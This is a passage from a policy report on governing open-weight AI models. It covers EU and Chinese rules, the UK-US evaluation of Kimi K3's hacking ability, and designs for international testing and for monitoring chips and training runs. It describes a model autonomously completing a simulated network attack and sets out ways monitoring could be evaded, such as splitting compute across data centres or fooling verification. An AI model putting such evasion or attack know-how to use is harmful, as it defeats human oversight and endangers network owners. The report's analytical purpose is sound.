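The developer of such a model must reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft, report serious incidents and test it, including with simulated attacks. These duties apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The EU's voluntary code of practice helps developers comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that open models are very difficult to monitor after release, so the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model.

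Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. That order could stop a cloud provider from selling access to the model, but it wouldn't delete the copies on private servers. A developer might also try to avoid the EU's AI Act by excluding European users in its licence. Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4 barred people and companies based in the EU from using the model, but like other licence terms, this would not stop a criminal.

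The Act can still protect people outside Europe. If Moonshot wants European customers and so tests its next model more thoroughly to satisfy the Commission, the testing benefits everyone whom an untested release might have harmed. This protection depends on how much the developer values the European market and on whether the Commission is willing to fine a company that gives its product away.

### What the Chinese draft means for published weights

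China's government has the most direct power over the strongest open models, because most of their developers are Chinese. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, through the law or otherwise. Chinese officials evidently did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

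On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the previous version, lists prohibited technologies, which companies may not export, and a larger number of restricted ones, which they may export only under certain conditions.

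According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the AI technologies on China's prohibited list include AI-driven generation of malicious code, core technology from models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and agents for critical infrastructure, defence and central government work. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws is only on the restricted list.

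According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, a large model's core technology goes on the restricted list if the model meets any one of three conditions: its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, it has at least two trillion weights, or it ranks among the world's ten most capable models. By the estimate above, Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to meet the first condition, but its 2.8 trillion weights meet the second. DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion weights but qualifies because it ranks in the top ten.

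What happens next depends on how the model leaves China. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) sets out the commerce ministry's explanation:

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or other online service | No export licence |
| Open-source technology already in the public domain | Outside the controls |
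| New open-source release | Automatic licensing available |
| Deployment abroad on the developer's own cloud | Automatic licensing available |
| Other local deployment abroad | Subject to export control |

The draft therefore does not affect Kimi K3's published weights. A new open-source release that involves restricted technology would count as an export, but the company could use the automatic procedure. The Xinhua report *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) quotes the ministry as describing this procedure, roughly, as "report and export at once". The ministry's explanation does not define open source, which matters because most open-weight models are not open source in the strict sense. The magazine article treats Kimi K3 and the open version of Qwen3.8-Max as exempt, apparently because their weights are published.

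Automatic licensing makes it easier to export restricted technologies, but technologies on the prohibited list cannot be licensed. A general model that can write malicious code might count as an ordinary model, a restricted tool for finding flaws, or a prohibited tool for generating malware. If officials chose the strictest classification, they could block a new release despite the easier treatment of open source. The ministry's general statements about openness do not settle how officials would classify a model like GLM-5.3.

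Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance. 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026) reproduces the official announcement, under which companies mainly report the names of the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. These details suit a sale to one customer better than a release to the world. They do not include safety test results, so the government cannot tell from the registration whether a model is dangerous.

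In practice, open release has continued. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October, six days after the draft came out, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account as adding that AI companies "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual". Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, although the model's roughly three trillion weights exceed the proposed limit of two trillion.

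The draft also serves purposes other than safety. The magazine article traces it partly to Manus, an AI agent whose makers moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy the business for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. In April 2026, China ordered the parties to undo the deal. Controls on transfers of ownership would make a similar sale harder, but they would have little effect on whether criminals can download a model.

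### Xi's call for openness and control

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster disagrees with observers who took this as a firm commitment to open weights, because Xi's next point was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. The wording about openness also dates back to a 2017 government plan, which predates modern language models. Webster concluded in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

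The October draft supports this reading. The commerce ministry gives safety and control as its first reason for the AI controls and encouragement of open source as its second, reversing the order of Xi's two points. The procedure it has built currently favours release. If officials later decided that a model was too dangerous, they could slow release by withdrawing automatic licensing for that kind of model, without creating a new system.

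Beijing has good reasons not to restrict open release lightly. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, argues that open release partly makes up for American chip controls, because developers around the world help to improve Chinese models. Webster adds that open release brings Chinese companies attention, investment and talent. Webster thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests could change the government's mind, but that a threat to Communist Party rule is less likely to, because the state already monitors the internet closely. Even so, officials have reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai among the companies they consulted.

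Lawfare criticises the common American assumption that the United States should not regulate AI because China will not. The Chinese draft partly supports that criticism, since it shows that Beijing is willing to regulate its AI companies. But an American developer that accepted strict safety tests could not count on its Chinese competitors facing the same ones. The two governments also restrict different things. In June the United States treated remote access to two closed models as an export, while the Chinese draft covers the transfer of the model itself but excludes remote access.

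### Banning Chinese models at home

A government that cannot stop a foreign release can still forbid its own residents to use the model. The House committees recommended a ban in American federal systems, and some administration officials suggested wider restrictions in retaliation for alleged distillation. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "open source is not open season on American IP". The article treats this as a trade argument about unfair competition.

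A ban could protect the organisations that obey it. An agency that doesn't run a Chinese model can't be harmed by a flaw hidden in the model's weights, and won't come to depend on the next version. These are good reasons for strict rules in military and intelligence systems, where a hidden flaw could do great damage and the government can pay for an alternative. They are weaker reasons to ban low-stakes uses, such as a restaurant using Qwen to answer questions about its opening hours.

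A ban would do far less to stop attackers. Someone preparing to break into a hospital's network has already decided to commit a serious crime, so a rule about which model to use is unlikely to deter them. Many attackers also live in countries where American law has little force. They can keep using the copies they have, download new ones from sites outside the United States, or rent a server abroad. Extending the ban to American hosts and download sites would inconvenience some casual offenders, but a determined group would need only one working copy.

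Meanwhile, the ban could make defence harder. If hackers used Chinese models, American security teams would have good reason to test their own systems with the same models. Hugging Face's staff needed a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, after closed models refused to help them. In the earlier invented example, 2% of 3,000 attacks a year succeeded and each success cost $100,000, for a total of $6 million. If the ban left the number of attacks unchanged but weakened defenders enough to raise the success rate to 3%, the harm would rise to $9 million. An exemption for security work would avoid much of this loss if small companies and hospitals could use it without a long application.

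## International evaluation: existing bodies and possible designs

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American testing institutes, AISI and CAISI, published a joint evaluation of how well the model could hack. Two governments had tested a third country's open-weight model before its weights came out, which is roughly what many proposals for international evaluation call for, but they could only publish the result.

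### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI relied mainly on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. For each flaw, the model tries to progress in stages from reaching the faulty code and crashing it, to reading and writing memory that should be off limits, to taking over the flow of the program, to running code of an attacker's choosing. The institutes also used "The Last Ones", the simulated company network on which AISI had tested earlier open models.

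| | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken to the final stage | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |

The American ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking, which scored 24% and reached step 11 on average.

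The most worrying result, which does not show in the averages, is that Kimi K3 completed the entire network attack in one of its ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. The test network was deliberately built with a path for the attacker, which a real network may not have. Four closed models had already completed the attack, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts.

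Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. The institutes tested the American models with the safeguards around them switched off, to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how far Kimi K3 trailed in skill than of which model would be more useful to a criminal.

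The institutes called the evaluation preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only a selection of their tests, and they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They also reported no results for a fine-tuned version. (They updated the page on 12 August, so some of the details may be later than the first version.)

*Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. The evaluation had therefore given defenders four days' notice. It contained no recommendation about the release, and neither government has authority over a company in Beijing. Even if Kimi K3 had matched the best American models, Moonshot could still have published the weights on the same day unless the Chinese government had intervened.

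### A network of institutes without China

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network includes the home governments of Meta, Amazon and Mistral, but not China, where most of the strongest open-weight models come from.

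The members have run three joint testing exercises, the first two in November 2024 and February 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes one of these two, in which institutes measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third exercise tested agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. UK AISI says the purpose is to refine shared methods, so the exercises serve more to improve testing than to judge particular models. The United States is a member but is not listed as a participant in either the language exercise or the agent exercise.

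In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, which is for independent organisations that evaluate AI. The voluntary guidance covers how to define a test's purpose, make results comparable across testers, and bring out everything a model can do. The network's members still represent their own countries. In a February update on the network, CAISI (2026) promised to keep promoting rigorous measurement and to "advocate for U.S. interests". A Chinese developer could reasonably doubt that the network would judge its models neutrally.

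### What governments have promised

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart them when they met in Beijing in May 2026. During Xi's state visit to Washington that September, the two countries set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

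Neither promise requires anyone to test a model. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

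The two presidents met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

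The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was one of three wider initiatives that appeared in the same month. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents. A company could therefore keep its promise on testing without running a test if it decided that the test was not appropriate. The signatories set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

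On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*). The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. Both proposals include some kind of independent check, but governments have yet to decide what that would mean in practice.

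### Who should do the testing

A developer's own government can order it to cooperate, but may be slow to find fault because it may also want its companies to beat foreign ones. A rival government would like to show that foreign models are dangerous, and the developer has good reason not to trust it with secrets. An international body could be more neutral, but it would need permission to work in each country and would have to compete with AI companies for a small number of specialists.

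These testers could also work together, in which case it matters a great deal how they handle disagreements. The table extends the earlier invented example, in which 100 of 1,000 models are over a danger threshold, and a test catches 80% of those but wrongly fails 10% of the rest. It shows the effect of adding testers who are equally good and make independent mistakes.

| Rule for stopping a release | Models over the threshold that pass, of 100 | Other models wrongly stopped, of 900 | Chance of at least one bad release in 40 |
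|---|---|---|---|
| One tester fails it | 20 | 90 | 62% |
| Either of two testers fails it | 4 | 171 | 20% |
| Both of two testers fail it | 36 | 9 | 80% |
| Two of three testers fail it | 10 | 25 | 38% |

If the US and Chinese governments each tested every model and either could block a release, few dangerous models would get through, but each government could also block the other's companies out of spite. If blocking a release required both to agree, each could protect its own companies. With a third tester that both trust and a majority vote, dangerous models would be approved less often and safe ones blocked less often than with a single tester, and neither government could decide the outcome alone. The third tester could be an international body or the AI safety institute of a country that has good relations with both, such as Singapore.

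The benefit depends on the testers making different mistakes, and the network's otherwise sensible effort to standardise methods makes that less likely. Testers need a common way of reporting results, but they should write at least some of their tests separately.

### What testers need to see

At the lowest level of access, testers use a model as any customer would. For a closed model, this shows how well the safeguards work, but not how dangerous the model would be without them. At the next level, the developer switches the safeguards off. For an open-weight model, testers also have to fine-tune it, either with their own copy of the weights or on the developer's machines under its supervision.

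Testers also need to give the model good tools. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) quotes Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, who argues that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do. The developer of a closed service can show testers most of that system, but testers of an open model have to guess what it will be because every user can build a different one.

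International testing should be easier to arrange for open models than for closed ones. A closed model's weights are among its owner's most valuable secrets, and a company would normally be very reluctant to give them to a foreign government. A developer that plans to publish its weights in two weeks would only be giving the testers early access. However, if the model fails the tests and the developer decides not to publish it, the foreign government may be left with a dangerous model that nobody else outside the developer has. It would be safer for the testers to test the model on site, using machines that the developer or a neutral country controls, and leave with only the results.

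Export rules could hinder international testing. Sending unpublished weights abroad for a test would probably fall under China's draft controls, and the US order of June 2026 covered even remote access. Any agreement on testing would need an exemption for testers.

The institutes published their evaluation of Kimi K3 only a week after the model appeared. A fixed testing period of, say, six weeks would allow more thorough tests, and would add about six weeks to the lag if developers had not already allowed for it.

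### Keeping dangerous tests secret

Testers are often most reluctant to publish their most informative tests. A detailed set of questions about making a virus would help a terrorist, and developers can train their next model on any published test. But a developer whose model fails a secret test cannot tell whether the test was fair.

In an article that UK AISI summarises, the Canadian institute recommends selective disclosure, in which evaluators explain what a test is for and how it works but withhold dangerous details, such as biological or hacking data and successful jailbreaks. Outsiders can then criticise the method but can't check the individual questions.

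Before receiving a model, a tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the test file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing the file changes the code, so an expert whom both sides trust could later confirm that the tester had not rewritten the test to make that model fail. The hash would not show whether the original test was fair.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) regularly tests whether laboratories can identify the chemicals in samples whose contents it already knows. When it collects a real sample, it sends portions to at least two of the laboratories that have passed. A similar test could work for institutes that evaluate AI models. A developer could train two versions of a small model, one with virology papers and one without, and every institute would have to say which was which. A government could then trust the results of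 a foreign institute that passed, without seeing its test questions.

Some tests will stay secret even from allies. Undisclosed software flaws make excellent tests of hacking ability because no model has seen them, but an intelligence agency is unlikely to share them with a foreign testing centre. International hacking tests will therefore probably use somewhat older flaws, and will miss some of what the strongest models can do.

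### Where to set the threshold

The wording of a threshold can decide whether a model passes. Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models in hacking ability, so it would have easily passed a rule that no open model may advance the frontier in that area. But it completed a simulated company attack by itself once in ten attempts, and would have failed a rule that no open model may do so.

The first rule is relative, like the limit Moonshot later set for itself, so it loosens as closed models improve. The second is absolute, so as models improve, nearly every new open model would eventually fail it, even after companies had strengthened their networks and the attack no longer mattered much. An absolute threshold therefore needs regular review, based on how well defenders are doing rather than on what the latest closed model can do.

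CAISI already has a scale that could support an absolute threshold. It combines results from many tasks into one score, and each 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has even odds of solving a task, a model scoring 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance. A treaty could set a limit on such a scale without naming any model. But Kimi K3's estimated score had a wide margin of error because it came from a single test, and with a margin that wide, a developer whose model scored just over the limit could reasonably dispute the result. Governments would need to agree in advance whether a model fails when its best estimate is over the limit or only when nearly all of its margin of error is.

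France's institute advises testers with little time to work out first what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. The same advice would suit treaty negotiators. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing similarly needs an agreed definition of a serious incident. Without one, the first alert is likely to start an argument about whether it was justified.

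The computing-power thresholds in Europe's AI Act and China's draft are easy to check and can identify models that deserve a closer look, but they don't measure how dangerous a model is.

### Blocking a release or only informing people

A test can be useful even if it only provides information. Software companies can release fixes sooner, hosts can decline to offer a model or monitor its users more closely, and customers can choose a safer model. With an open model, people need the results early enough to act on them, and four days gives them very little time.

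The power to block is much stronger and easier to abuse, since a government could use it to suppress a competitor or a critic. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall quotes, doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models. His objection applies to restrictions in a single country and would be much weaker if every country with leading developers had the same rule.

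An international body would not have to hold this power itself. It could report a failed test to the developer's home government, which would have to decide within a fixed time whether to stop the release, and would have to publish its reasons. The developer would wait for that decision. Governments would keep their sovereignty but could not quietly ignore a failed test. However, a government that wants its companies to outcompete foreign rivals might still approve the release. The two best-known proposals for an international regime deal with this problem in different ways.

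### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would leave companies and individual models to their national regulators. The scheme has four parts:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for how a country must oversee its AI developers.
2. The organisation audits each country's rules and regulators, and certifies those that meet the standards.
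3. Certified countries ban imports of goods made with AI from countries that fail. They can also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other things that AI developers need.
4. Applying these bans can itself be a condition of certification, so that members have a reason to enforce them.

Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits countries, and other governments can act on shortcomings by restricting airlines' access to their own markets. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator decided that its Mexican counterpart did not meet the international standards, so Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until September 2023.

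The threat gets stronger as more countries join. Suppose that meeting the standards costs a country $20 billion a year, and that losing the affected trade with every partner would cost it $100 billion a year. If losses are proportional to trade, the country gains by joining only once partners with more than a fifth of that trade have joined. Small countries would therefore follow the big markets, but the big markets would need some other reason to join first.

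This scheme has a gap, because an import ban would not stop people in certified countries from downloading a dangerous open-weight model published in an uncertified one. The ban would penalize the uncertified country's other exports, so it would work only if that country's government cared enough about them to restrain its developers. Governments would also struggle to tell which goods were "made with AI" when a programming tool as prominent as Cursor could run on a Chinese model without its users knowing. A ban on everything made with any help from AI would cover so much trade that governments might never dare to use it.

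This design would appeal to the United States because American officials would keep supervising American companies, with no foreigners inside the laboratories, while Chinese developers came under comparable rules. But the United States might not qualify, because it has no federal law requiring tests before release. Congress would have to pass one. China might not qualify either. Its government has far more control over its companies, but the registration procedure in its draft export rules does not require safety results. The European Union is closest to qualifying.

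China would have a strong reason to join if certification brought access to advanced chips. Without that access, the threat of a ban on chip sales is weak, since China already can't buy the best chips. American officials restrict chips largely for military reasons, so they are unlikely to lift those controls just because China passes an audit of its civilian AI rules. The import ban would still matter to China because it exports so much. But Beijing might see the ban as another trade weapon, and could retaliate with trade restrictions of its own.

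An organisation of this kind would also struggle to give a great power a failing assessment. The Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not put Russia on its blacklist, despite Ukraine's requests.

### Inspecting developers directly

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) compares four kinds of institution. The first is a commission that would build scientific agreement about AI, as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. The second would run joint research on safety, and the third would help more countries use advanced AI. The fourth, called an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set international standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. In its strongest form, it would send its own inspectors to developers.

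Under one possible design, a developer planning to release an open-weight model above a certain size or score would notify an international inspection agency. Inspectors from several countries would test the model on the developer's machines, including after fine-tuning. The agency would send its findings to the developer and its home government, then publish a version without the dangerous details. Depending on the treaty, a failed test would either give the government a deadline to respond or stop the release.

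The agency's main advantage over certification is that it would test models itself rather than rely on national regulators. An audit of countries can establish that a regulator exists and has good rules, but may miss that it approves a favoured company's models without proper scrutiny. The agency would also give every developer the same test. Its main problem is speed, because treaty organisations often take years to revise a standard, and a useful test of hacking ability can be out of date in months. To keep the tests current, governments would have to agree on their purpose and leave the contents to technical staff.

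The common comparison between an international AI agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency is discouraging. The nuclear treaty recognises five states as having nuclear weapons, including the United States and China, and lets those five choose which of their civilian sites the agency may inspect. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, two of the countries from which nuclear inspectors can demand the least. Enriched uranium is also easier to measure than software, and finding undeclared models is a problem for monitoring.

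Chemical weapons inspections are a more hopeful precedent. Inspectors from the OPCW routinely visit commercial chemical plants in both countries, so neither government objects in principle to foreigners examining private companies. But Congress allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. An AI agency would probably have to accept similar exceptions, which would cover the models that matter most to an army.

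The United States and China would each rather inspect the other's AI models than open their own to inspection. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value even talks on AI safety for what they reveal about China's progress and weak points. Chinese officials presumably see the same opportunity to learn about the United States. An agency that examined only open-weight models would mostly inspect Chinese companies, so Beijing would have little reason to agree to it. If the agency also examined closed models, American laboratories would have more secrets at risk.

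Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that stronger American open models would make a deal with China easier. In Hedlin's view, the two countries' commitments would be comparable if both published frontier models, but if only China did, an American proposal for safety standards would look like a pretext for holding back Chinese companies. Since Hedlin wrote in September, Meta has released Muse Spark Open and Amazon has released Ergo, so an agreement on open weights would now affect American models too.

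This gives both governments a reason to start with models whose weights are about to become public, since most of what inspectors would learn would soon be available to everyone. Some Chinese specialists want to start with something even narrower. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, cites a scholar at Tsinghua University who considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic, and recommends technical exchanges on evaluation and joint or parallel exercises. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) also argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

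As an easy first exercise, American and Chinese institutes could each test Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo independently and then compare scores. Both models are already public, so nobody would have to reveal a secret or delay a release. If the scores differed widely, the two governments would know that their testers were not yet ready to judge a release that either side wanted to stop.

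## Monitoring chips, training runs, hosts and incidents

A testing agency can examine only the models it knows about. Even if American and Chinese institutes agreed on every score for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, neither would learn whether the other country was secretly training something stronger, or what people were doing with copies they had already downloaded. Monitoring is meant to provide this information, but how much an outsider can see depends on the stage of a model's life cycle.

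| Stage | What a monitor can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sale | Output of a few factories, most large sales | Smuggled chips, older stock |
| Data centre construction | Large sites | Small or disguised sites |
| Training | Runs that developers declare | Undeclared runs |
| Publication | The file and the account that posted it | Private transfers |
| Use through a host | Customers, and requests if the host logs them | Hosts in uncooperative countries |
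| Use of a private copy | Incidents that someone traces to it | Almost everything else |

### Chips and data centres

Advanced chips are fairly easy to track when they are made because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC makes almost all the leading chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. A monitor could count chips as they leave the factory and record each transfer until they reach a data centre.

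The records for existing chips are much worse. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to a company, and attributes about 1.1 million of the others to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The data centres it has located hold only 15% of the total, but it looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government with inspectors and spies would find more. Smuggling makes the count less certain. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in eight months before the US Justice Department broke it up.

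Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, a typical rate for training, those chips would take about a month to perform 10²⁵ operations:

10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 2.5 million seconds = 10²⁵

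That is the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Reaching 10²⁶, the threshold in China's draft export rules, would take the same site most of a year. Someone with a data centre too small for satellites to find reliably could therefore quite quickly exceed a limit set at the EU's threshold. The 10,000 chips would be 0.3% of the 3.4 million in the mixed group.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous models need less computing power, monitors will lose the ability to find hidden sites before they lose the ability to track new chips or watch known sites. If governments tracked every new chip, they would only have to search for the old ones, which become less useful as they age. Each year without tracking adds to the number of untracked chips they would have to find.

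### The American rule on remote access

A developer can also train a model on rented chips in another country. The US interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. The Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing chip restrictions.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has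 about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the rate assumed above, they would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations.

The rule also covers data centres that take on such customers later, and counts linked data centres as one. Data centres that already had such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule separately requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies.

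To comply, data centre operators will have to find out who owns their customers and how much computing power each one uses, which an international monitor would also want to know. But the rule doesn't require anyone to find out what a customer is training, or whether it is safe. A Chinese company might also rent slightly less than the threshold from each of several unlinked data centres. A big training run split between them would be slow, but work such as collecting a model's answers for distillation would be easy to split. The rule also gives China no information in return, so it is a poor substitute for an agreement in which each side can check the other.

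### Rerunning parts of a training run

Training a harmless model and training a dangerous one can take the same chips and the same amount of power. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for developers to prove what they had trained without revealing their data or weights to inspectors. The scheme has six steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. The developer can't predict when this will happen, so it can't swap in a harmless model beforehand.
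2. The chip logs a hash of the snapshot, so that any later change to the file would show.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the data, the settings and full copies of the weights from different stages. It gives inspectors the hashes of these files.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from an international register, check them for tampering and read their logs.
5. The developer must supply a transcript that explains each logged snapshot. On a sealed computer cluster that both sides trust, inspectors rerun a few short stretches of the training and check that they get nearly the same weights.
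6. Programs on that cluster check whether the run complied with the rules, for example on computing power, training data or test scores, and report only the result.

The inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a forbidden run left snapshots on a fraction q of the world's chips, and inspectors check n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the run used 1% of the chips, checking 230 would give them a 90% chance of catching it. If it used 0.1%, they would have to check about 2,300 for the same chance.

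Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips would take about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 inspectors in 2021. With today's 20 million chips and Shavit's other assumptions, the number would be about 470, or 47 if the limit were 10²⁶. (The guarantee strictly covers runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from before a run reaches the limit doesn't show a violation.)

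Hiring a few hundred inspectors would be easier than solving the technical problems. Many existing chips lack the security features the scheme needs. Repeating a training run gives slightly different results, so inspectors have to accept an approximate match. Researchers have already found ways to fool earlier tests of this kind. Advanced chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no simple way to tell which jobs should leave snapshots.

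Reinforcement learning is harder still to verify. Shavit suggests that developers commit to their training data in advance, which would make it difficult to invent a false training history later. But in reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its data during training, so the developer can't know all of it beforehand. This matters more now that developers do so much training after pretraining, as Moonshot did to turn Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro.

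### Six ways to catch a false declaration

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining several methods so that anyone cheating has to defeat all of them. It divides verification into four questions: whether the developer trained the model it declared, whether that model meets the rules, whether the known data centres did undeclared work, and whether there are hidden data centres.

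A cheat will look for the question that inspectors are worst at answering. If they catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, a careful cheat faces a risk of about 20%. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions:

| Layer | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Some exist, but are probably not secure enough |
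| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Need development, and possibly new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Inspectors compare power use with declared work and rerun parts of it | Need development and large-scale production |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Could start soon |
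| National intelligence | Governments use spies and intercepted communications | Already exists |

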